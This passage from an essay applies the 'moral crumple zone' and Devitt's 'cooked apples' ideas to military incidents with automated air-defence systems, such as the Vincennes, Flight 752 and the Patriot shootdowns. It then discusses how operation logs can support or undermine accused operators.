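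The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

Devitt (2022) argues that armed forces like to explain civilian deaths by "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whom the institution puts in positions where they can't decide well. In Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they know the situation, are able to act and are free to choose. Someone misinformed by others is not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth.

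The Tornado's Patriot crew fit this description closely. They had a misleading label, poor communications and training to trust the system. Devitt also expects society to punish such operators, but it didn't punish this crew. The British inquiry looked mainly at causes outside their control, so they did not become a crumple zone either. They may still have suffered what Devitt calls moral injury, the psychological harm of taking part in something that violates one's own values, which an acquittal does not prevent.

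The Vincennes case fits the idea of the crumple zone better on blame than on punishment. When the findings leaked, Time magazine observed that blame had fallen on the operators and not on the machines. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, yet he recommended changing its displays so that a captain could see whether an aircraft was climbing. A system can perform as designed and still be badly designed for its users. However, the only officer censured had a correct altitude within view and did not look at it, so by Devitt's test that officer was at least partly to blame.

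Flight 752 may be the strongest example of a crumple zone. The person closest to the launch received by far the longest sentence, for a decision made with a misaligned radar and a broken communications link. This reading is uncertain because the evidence is secret. If the commander's own crew misaligned the radar, or if the rules plainly required them to hold fire, the commander had more control than someone in a crumple zone is assumed to have.

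In the Gettysburg case, the captain took most of the blame but was also one of the people responsible for the ship's training and equipment. The investigators also criticised officers above the captain, and the Navy admitted to software defects. The theory would fit this case only if the undisclosed sanctions fell mostly on junior sailors. The Belgorod officers could be a purer case of "cooked apples" if they had no weapon able to stop a ballistic missile, but their trial was closed, so we cannot check whether they had one.

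In 2015, an American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 people involved, with measures that included reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt cites the attack and argues that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to it. But those punished included a general as well as aircrew.

The cases therefore support Devitt's claim that operators are put in untenable positions more than they support the prediction that operators will face consequences for it. Devitt proposes that researchers interview operators before a system enters service, asking at which points they felt able and free to decide. Such interviews would be useful for a battery like the one in Kuwait, but would have been less useful on the Vincennes, where the officer felt sure but was wrong.

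### Logs as evidence for and against an operator

The Navy sent the Vincennes's data tapes to a laboratory under chain of custody, and analysts used them to reconstruct the engagement second by second. The tapes contradicted the ship's report that the airliner was descending. They also helped the captain by showing how little time there had been.

The petty officer's testimony conflicted with the tapes, and a prosecutor who had only those two pieces of evidence might have concluded that the sailor was lying. The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and the firm expectation of an attack had led the sailor to reject data that didn't fit.

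Records of equipment faults can also support one person's defense and weaken another's. A log showing that the Gettysburg's screens gave no warning of the IFF failure would help the sailors who had just come on watch, while weeks of earlier fault reports would hurt the officers who should have read them. Investigators therefore need to know who saw each report, not just that the ship had it on record.

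The crucial time for Pashkov is when the crew chief said the target was a helicopter. If this came 20 seconds after the first report, Pashkov had up to 100 seconds to act on it. If it came after 110 seconds, he had at most ten. "Two minutes" describes both situations, although the second is much easier to excuse.

Even a detailed log can be incomplete. The Defense Science Board found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. In the F/A-18 case, a record of what the tactical director's console displayed about the "ready" order would help show whether the display or the director's memory had failed.

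Suppliers now sell record-keeping as a legal safeguard. Devitt quotes marketing for Palantir's AI platform, which advertises a "secure digital record of operations" to reduce legal and ethical risks, and criticises it for putting responsibility back on the users. Such a record may not protect them if it keeps every click but not the software version, the image on the screen or the warnings that the software suppressed, because it will then document the operator's mistakes better than the supplier's.

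Operators also need access to the record. The armed force usually holds it, and may have reasons to keep it secret that are unrelated to the operator's guilt. After flight 752, Iran did not disclose critical evidence for its claim of human error. A fair system would automatically preserve the full recording after any mistaken attack and give the defence the same copy as the prosecution, in a closed court if necessary. Otherwise the operator has to rely on memory, which the Vincennes inquiry showed can be very unreliable after a few minutes of combat.
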